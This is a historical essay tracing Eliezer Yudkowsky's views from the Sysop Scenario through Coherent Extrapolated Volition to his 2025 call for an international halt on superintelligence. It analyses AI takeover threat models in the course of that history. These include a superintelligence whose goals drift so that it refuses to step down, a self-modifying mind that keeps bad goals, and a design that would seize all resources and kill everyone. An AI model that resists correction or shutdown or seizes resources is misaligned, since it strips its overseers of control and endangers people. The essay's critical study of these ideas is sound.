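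Corwin also asked why he couldn't just leave. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop would already pervade all the matter in the Solar System, including whatever Corwin's starship was made of, and that anything Corwin built at Alpha Centauri would spread the Sysop further. In August 2001, Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, wrote that people could get rid of the Sysop altogether, but they would have to convince it that this was the most Friendly action.

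### Keeping ahead of everyone else

Jim Fehlinger pointed out that a Sysop would have to out-think any group of people who might conspire against it. As people became more intelligent, it would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, and over such a long time it might change in a way nobody had foreseen. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had chosen the role, not one programmed for it, and that it would give up the role if the arrangement failed. People could then leave in a lifeboat.

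The reply deals with Fehlinger's worry that the AI would be stuck in a job that no longer made sense, but not with the other worry, that its goals might drift. If they have drifted, the AI may no longer want to step down when it should.

The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, argued more generally that an enlightened despot needs to know what everyone wants, so a Sysop would have to process about as much information as the rest of society. Either growth would have to stop, or society would exist inside a system that spent most of its resources watching itself. Some threats might also be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. Sandberg preferred a messy, evolving society in which disasters happened and people found countermeasures.

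Brian Atkins answered that the Sysop needed only to be as intelligent as the smartest individual under it. It could store what it learned about each new thing and send copies of itself wherever they were needed. This could well reduce the resources a Sysop needs, but it doesn't account for conspiracies. In another message that afternoon, Atkins warned that groups might gang up on an individual even if everyone were equally intelligent. A Sysop would control the hardware its opponents used, which may matter more than intelligence, but he didn't make that argument.

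He also thought the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it. But running a program shows only what it has done so far, not what it will do later, so Sandberg's point about undecidable threats stands. Also, by the rule Yudkowsky had given Corwin, simulating a person in enough detail creates another person with rights, so the Sysop couldn't freely run and erase such simulations. Atkins gave a better answer in December, when he wrote on SL4 that a Sysop didn't have to provide perfect safety to be worth having.

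### Predicting a mind that rewrites itself

One objection was that nobody could guarantee a self-modifying mind would stay benevolent without being able to predict how it would grow. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, demanded proof that the AI would keep to its constraints at every step of an explosion in complexity. He also doubted that the AI itself could predict what its next version would do, and cited Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof.

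Yudkowsky said he didn't propose to predict the growth. He argued that you can tell a skyscraper from a hut without predicting how their molecules will behave, and that he could be confident the Sun wouldn't explode, "Godel be damned". Similarly, he thought programmers should aim for the middle of the space of friendly minds, where disputes about its exact borders wouldn't matter.

This is a reasonable answer to the demand for formal proof, since engineers rely on many things they can't prove. But an AI, unlike a skyscraper, could redesign itself, and Leitl had asked whether it would *stay* in the middle. Samantha Atkins, a software developer on the list, wrote that Yudkowsky had shown neither that friendly space was well enough defined nor that he could keep an AI inside it. She wanted details of the design. Nine months later *Creating Friendly AI* supplied many, and its account of error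 correction at least proposed a reason why an AI would return to the middle after a mistake.

It didn't persuade everyone. In December 2001 Brian Atkins wrote on SL4 that a seed mind that stayed Friendly would not choose to become something too risky. Jeff Bone called this tautological. As a statement about safety it is, because it assumes the mind stays Friendly, and the whole risk is that it might not. Bone still thought the Institute's plan was the best anyone had.

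### The Earthweb

Alex Bokov thought people could avoid handing everything to an AI. His alternative came from *Earthweb*, a novel by Marc Stiegler in which people solve problems together over a network, partly by betting on the answers. Bokov argued in September 2000 that such a system would be easier to build than a superintelligence, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly good enough to prevent a technological disaster.

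Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, accepted that an Earthweb could outperform any individual. It could pile thousands of flashes of genius on top of one another, though each flash would still have to fit inside one human head. His main objection was that good ideas don't enforce themselves. He also doubted that betting could settle a question like Friendly AI. Markets improve because bad bettors lose money and drop out, which takes repeated questions of a similar kind with clear outcomes, and nobody can run the creation of superintelligence several times. (The message links to a page about SL4 on sysopmind.com, so the site was open by 17 September 2000, 24 days before the link to the *Principles*. A message from a subscriber called Paul shows that it also held the SL4 archive by April 2001.)

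Bokov asked why enforcement should be harder for a consensus of humans than for an AI, if both gave their orders through the same operating system for matter. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would itself have to be superintelligent. He argued that programmers couldn't even secure Java's sandboxes, which were meant to stop untrusted programs from doing damage, so an attacker would soon break a human-designed system for the whole Solar System. This answers Bokov's question without assuming anything about Friendliness.

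Yudkowsky was half right about benevolence. Humans do make stupid and cruel decisions, so an Earthweb isn't friendly by definition. But he compared real humans with a "well-built" Sysop, when the dispute was over whether anyone could build one well. He called superintelligence "solid" and the Earthweb "air and shadow". Samantha Atkins couldn't see how he could say that with a straight face when all he had was theory and good intentions. She thought a network built from people would be more likely to understand them, and that humans might improve themselves enough to get through the crisis. A year later Bokov cited governments and corporations as evidence that superhuman entities wouldn't be friendly. Yudkowsky denied that they were superhuman and wrote, "A corporation of Neanderthals cannot outsmart a human".

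### Giving up the Sysop

The Institute had already begun to play down the scenario. In August 2001 Brian Atkins told Sandberg that the Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website "months ago" and now used the term "Transition Guide". However, *Creating Friendly AI*, published that June, has a section on the Sysop and another on the Transition Guide.

On 5 December Bradbury contrasted a democracy of power with a world in which "overlords" grant favours. Yudkowsky replied the next day, in capital letters, that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, Singularitarianism, the Institute or Friendly AI. He said it was one possible outcome under certain assumptions, and that he was tired of explaining it to people who instinctively pictured a tribal chief. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", he wrote. He was giving up on explaining the scenario,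 but still thought the objections to it were mistaken.

Six minutes later, at the request of the Australian writer Damien Broderick, Yudkowsky forwarded a defence of the idea that he had written for SL4. Broderick had suggested calling the Sysop a Custodian or Steward, and found the idea offensive under any name. Yudkowsky objected that these words implied political authority over people. He argued that a ruler has human motives for meddling, whereas a nonhuman mind that didn't want to boss anyone around could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. He thought the scenario was useful because it showed that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one solution. He called it "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether to do anything of the kind.

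That means the Institute wasn't planning to install a ruler, but it would still have built the mind that made the decision. The comparison with physics works only if that mind has the motives its designers intended. Yudkowsky made the comparison again in 2002, when a critic called absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil" and he asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. But nobody chose the laws of physics, and they can't change the way a mind's decisions can.

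### What remained of the first position

Yudkowsky was in as much of a hurry as before. In September 2000 he told Bokov that "we have to win as fast as possible, as simply as possible". In October 2001 Yudkowsky put the most likely date of the Singularity at 2008 to 2010, with the probability falling below 5% at 2005 and 2020. The estimate assumed no nuclear war and a functioning Singularity Institute.

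The new position is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's old claim that delay would not change humanity's basic options, since designers could now use an extra year to get a difficult design right. He could still argue that somebody else would use the year to build nanoweapons or a carelessly designed AI, but that would then be his only argument for speed.

He also kept his plan for a small private team to build the AI. Samantha Atkins called this "my nerds are smarter than your nerds", and thought it more arrogant to work in private than to build the AI at all. She wanted others to be able to check the work and use the technology. *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign in its policy chapter, and "selective support" with a plus. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called the paper's neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

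Finally, Yudkowsky still hoped for an objective morality that a superintelligence could discover. He had told Leitl that he no more expected the parts of a Sysop to disagree about goals than about the laws of arithmetic, and Samantha Atkins asked whether he was assuming a universal morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would accept. He left the question open in the *Principles*. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good", but if no such good existed, he would choose Apotheosis. He also allowed that superintelligences might be right to break humans up for spare atoms, in which case humans who understood the issues would agree and kill themselves.

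## The third position: Yudkowsky rejects much of what the site said

In January 2002 Yudkowsky still thought there might be an objective morality. "Singularity Fun Theory" argues that intelligent beings need never run out of fun, because each gain in intelligence seems to open many more problems than it exhausts. But Yudkowsky added that if morality was objective, fun would probably be beside the point and the page "totally irrelevant". Late that year, by his own account, he looked back at the AI he had been proposing since 1997 and realized it would have killed everyone.

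Yudkowsky decided he had to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled how hard it was to say "I'm not ready" in a field that respected people who had code, or at least promised to write some once they had funding. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he had never felt that it could really happen. He had long accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but had assumed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong.

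No document from the time shows when this change happened. On 1 October 2002 the Institute put up a new page urging people to work toward the Singularity. On 9 December Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organizations working on human intelligence enhancement, but that they would need at least $100 million a year and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A reader who quoted this message in 2008 couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had written it before or after he changed his mind. Flare's cancellation in 2003 would fit a decision to stop, though it could have had other causes.

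### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

In May 2004 Yudkowsky published a new account of what a Friendly AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

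The AI's task is to work out the volition of humankind. It would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition matters when people have desires they reject. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If Fred were the person he wanted to be, the idea would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

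Some of these estimates would be unreliable, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes were, how far they contradicted one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the present person. It would act only where the wishes of humankind cohered. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote.

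The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

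Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, not a permanent government. The AI would use its first estimate to work out what humanity would want it to do next, which might be to rewrite itself completely or switch itself off. The programmers could therefore make mistakes, as long as their first version was good enough to find them.

*Creating Friendly AI* had also tried to let the AI correct its programmers, but that AI learned what Friendliness was mainly from what a handful of programmers told it and from the standards by which they judged moral arguments. In 2004 Yudkowsky gave the AI a definite thing to estimate and based the estimate on everyone alive. He also no longer expected a single moral theory to settle everything. He thought it quite unlikely that there was an argument any open-minded human would have to accept, though the extrapolation would find it if there was.

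Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about consent. In the Sysop Scenario, nobody could affect another person without permission. He now wrote that he "used to be a 'protected memory' libertarian" and was no longer sure. He argued that a collective decision could establish individual rights later, but a system that began by giving each person an inviolable domain could never move to collective decisions. He was particularly worried that an AI that extrapolated a baby's wishes in isolation might turn it into something other than a human adult, because the plan for it to grow up human is in its genes and its parents, not in its mind.

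Christian Rovner, who had questioned Yudkowsky about the idea, was uneasy that a majority could decide to coerce a minority. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone, and he guessed that he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", and suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try again with a different design, but they could make at most three attempts in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

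This reduces the programmers' power but doesn't remove it. They still have to decide whose wishes count and what it means for someone to grow up well, and different answers could lead to different futures, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He also had no firm answer to a problem he had raised in the Sysop debates, that a sufficiently detailed prediction of a person might itself be a person. He hoped that rough statistics about the whole population would be enough, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

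He thought the hardest part was getting an AI to keep to any goal of this kind without wiping out humanity, rather than choosing the goal. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Because arguing about what humanity would want was more fun than working on this problem, he announced that SL4 subscribers would have to donate $10 to the Institute for every 48 hours of argument.

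Yudkowsky kept the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence" but called them misleading, and thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" more accurate. He joked that the paper would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. Two days later, he realized that he had confused a good starting point with a nice world to live in, and that his rules about how much agreement the AI needed might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first version. He left both the rules and the correction in the paper, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

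### The posts of 2008, checked against the essays

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about his mistakes for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on rationality. He called his past selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on. He worked from memory because he couldn't stand reading his old writing, and he admitted he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The surviving essays and messages are therefore an independent check on his memory, and they mostly agree with his account.

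Yudkowsky's writings from the time support his later account best on the reasons for haste. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled growing up believing that scientists and engineers were the good guys and people who wanted to regulate them were the bad guys. In 1997 or 1998 he argued with other enthusiasts who thought defence against nanotechnology would be easy, and he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He concluded that AI had to come first, so he went on doing what he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason". The *Plan* gives that reason at length, and the 1996 announcement of "Staring into the Singularity" shows that the demand for speed came before it.

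*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* deals with a deeper error, his belief that morality was a mystery that only a superintelligence could solve. He had turned this into an argument for building one, which appears in the Meaning of Life FAQ. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of an action is:

*p* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

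The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. One should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since humans had failed to discover that meaning, one should build a mind that could.

The arithmetic is correct, but the second term is zero only if nothing matters without objective meaning, and most people would want to go on living anyway. Suppose that building the AI is worth +1 if life has an objective meaning and −1 if it doesn't, because the AI then kills everyone, and that not building it is worth 0 either way. If *p* is 20%, building it has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Yudkowsky himself attributed the error to confusing what is right with whatever logic would compel any possible mind to act.

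In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky wrote that he began to see the problem in 2000, when it occurred to him that people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute, might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. He started to think about a fallback morality for that case, and this became his work on Friendly AI. The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* still has this structure, with Apotheosis as the fallback. But two months later *Creating Friendly AI* made Friendliness the AI's only supergoal, so he had already moved further than he remembered.

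*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, from 24 September, describes how little else he changed. Once he had a fallback, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to start again. He kept repeating the usual arguments against banning technology, which appear throughout the *Principles*. He also recalled that in 2001 he still regarded scientific openness as good and secrecy as bad. That is odd, because in 2000 he had dropped his open-source plan in favor of a private team. He may have been thinking of published theory rather than code.

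Yudkowsky describes the final break in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. While working on a science fiction story, he invented an unthinking physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all narrowed the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process need not be wise or consider whether its goal is worthwhile, so a superintelligence could steer the future towards anything.

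Looking at his old design this way, Yudkowsky thought it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He didn't spell out the steps, but presumably an AI that has to find out what is ultimately worth doing would first collect the computers and energy that help with almost any goal, and would never stop collecting them if no ultimate goal exists.

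Yudkowsky remembered that in 2001 he hadn't known whether a superintelligence could fill the future with something as pointless as paperclips. *Creating Friendly AI* had already described a superintelligence that destroyed humanity to work on the Riemann hypothesis. So he had thought of the danger, though he had hoped a Friendly AI would avoid it.

The same post says that *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* stuck too closely to the human mind. When Emil Gilliam pointed this out, Yudkowsky answered that people would find a completely alien mind too hard to design. He later compared this to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

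He was more forgiving about his refusal to define intelligence. He had seen researchers choose a narrow definition, write a program that met it and declare success. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he wrote that this had made him reject any mathematics of intelligence, and the *Plan* does dismiss the idea that a few simple principles would be enough. It was a bad mistake because it allowed him to reason vaguely, but it also led him to study the brain. The "codic cortex" in his seed AI design, modelled on the visual cortex, probably came from that reading.

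Yudkowsky's most flattering account of his earlier views dates from 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he claimed that his first question, after admitting that the problem of AI morality existed, was "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" That is only half true of September 2000, when he insisted both on getting it right the first time and on an AI that could recover from mistakes. He also wrote in 2004 that he had always assumed the programmers had no special moral privileges. But in the *Plan* he had named himself as the person to decide how to program the final AI, and had rejected a vote.

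### What yudkowsky.net kept

On yudkowsky.net, Yudkowsky dropped the word "Singularity" because it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He wrote instead about an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's term for the takeoff of a self-improving AI. He also argues there that the first such AI's goals matter because a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep its existing goals, including bad ones. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

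Yudkowsky's site map lists none of the main essays from sysopmind.com. "Staring into the Singularity", the *Plan*, the *Principles* and the Meaning of Life FAQ are all missing. "Fun Theory" is on the list, but the original page now has a notice that a later series on the website Less Wrong has made it obsolete.

He made one partial exception to his rule that everything dated 2002 or earlier was obsolete. *Levels of Organization* appears under "Older Essays", with a note that it is no use for building an AI but still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is also listed there, although it dates from after the cut-off.

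In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from late 2008, he still expected a rapid takeoff. He thought a self-improving AI would gain abilities very quickly if it gained them at all, and that the argument would hold even if this took two years. But he now thought the default result would be an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights. Its values might drift as it changed itself and then freeze forever.

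### From "as fast as possible" to a worldwide halt

In 2002 Yudkowsky had stopped only his own work. He still thought governments usually did harm when they delayed new technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year but caused at least 20,000.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He therefore thought that anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win. Another reader replied that getting there faster was pointless unless the result was good. That is a good reason not to build an unsafe AI, but other people could still build one.

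The objection was serious as long as Yudkowsky hoped that his own side would build the AI. He apparently still hoped so in 2013, when he said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that civilization wasn't handling the problem and described the mission as "just go do it".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This answers Legg, because nobody can lose to a competitor if everyone has to stop. It also contradicts the *Principles*, which argue that a ban would leave dangerous technology to outlaws. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to deal with outlaws by monitoring advanced computer chips and enforcing the agreement, if necessary by military force.

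Enforcing a halt looks more feasible now than it would have in 2001. Yudkowsky then expected to rent a supercomputer for a few days, which nobody would have noticed. Companies now train the strongest models in enormous data centres. But better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware, so a halt would also have to cover research, which is much harder to monitor. For research, the old objection that a halt would drive work into secrecy still has some force.

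No one had built a seed AI by the target date of 2010. By 2026, however, AI was doing a growing share of AI research. Yudkowsky had been right to ask what would happen when AIs did the research, but wrong about the date and most of the method. The systems came from large companies that trained them on huge amounts of data, not from a small team writing modules by hand in a new programming language.

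### Correction or pattern

People have read this history in two different ways. On one reading, Yudkowsky is unusual in having explained publicly and in detail how he went wrong. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* has become a standard reference for people who think a plan needs to stop. The Institute linked to it in its January 2024 strategy update, which made an international halt the Institute's aim. *Serious Flaws in CAST*, a November 2025 post about problems with a proposal for correctable AI, also linked to it.

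On the other reading, only the details have changed. In 2000 Yudkowsky warned that most of humanity would soon die in a nanotechnological war unless a small group built an AI in time, and in 2025 he warned that everyone would soon die because somebody would build one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) cites his early forecasts about nanotechnology and AI as reasons not to rely too heavily on his current ones, though its author later wrote that the overall claim about deference should be better defended or dropped. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens by comparing his beliefs about machines with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus.

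As the second reading holds, the stakes in Yudkowsky's story have always been total and the time short, and the missed dates are a good reason to distrust his timing. But that reading doesn't easily explain why he reversed his advice. He gave up the part of the story in which he and his friends saved the world by building a superintelligence, which was presumably the part he liked best. His reasons were that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness and that nobody knows how to design kindness into one, and neither depends on any date.

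In 2008, a reader called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.
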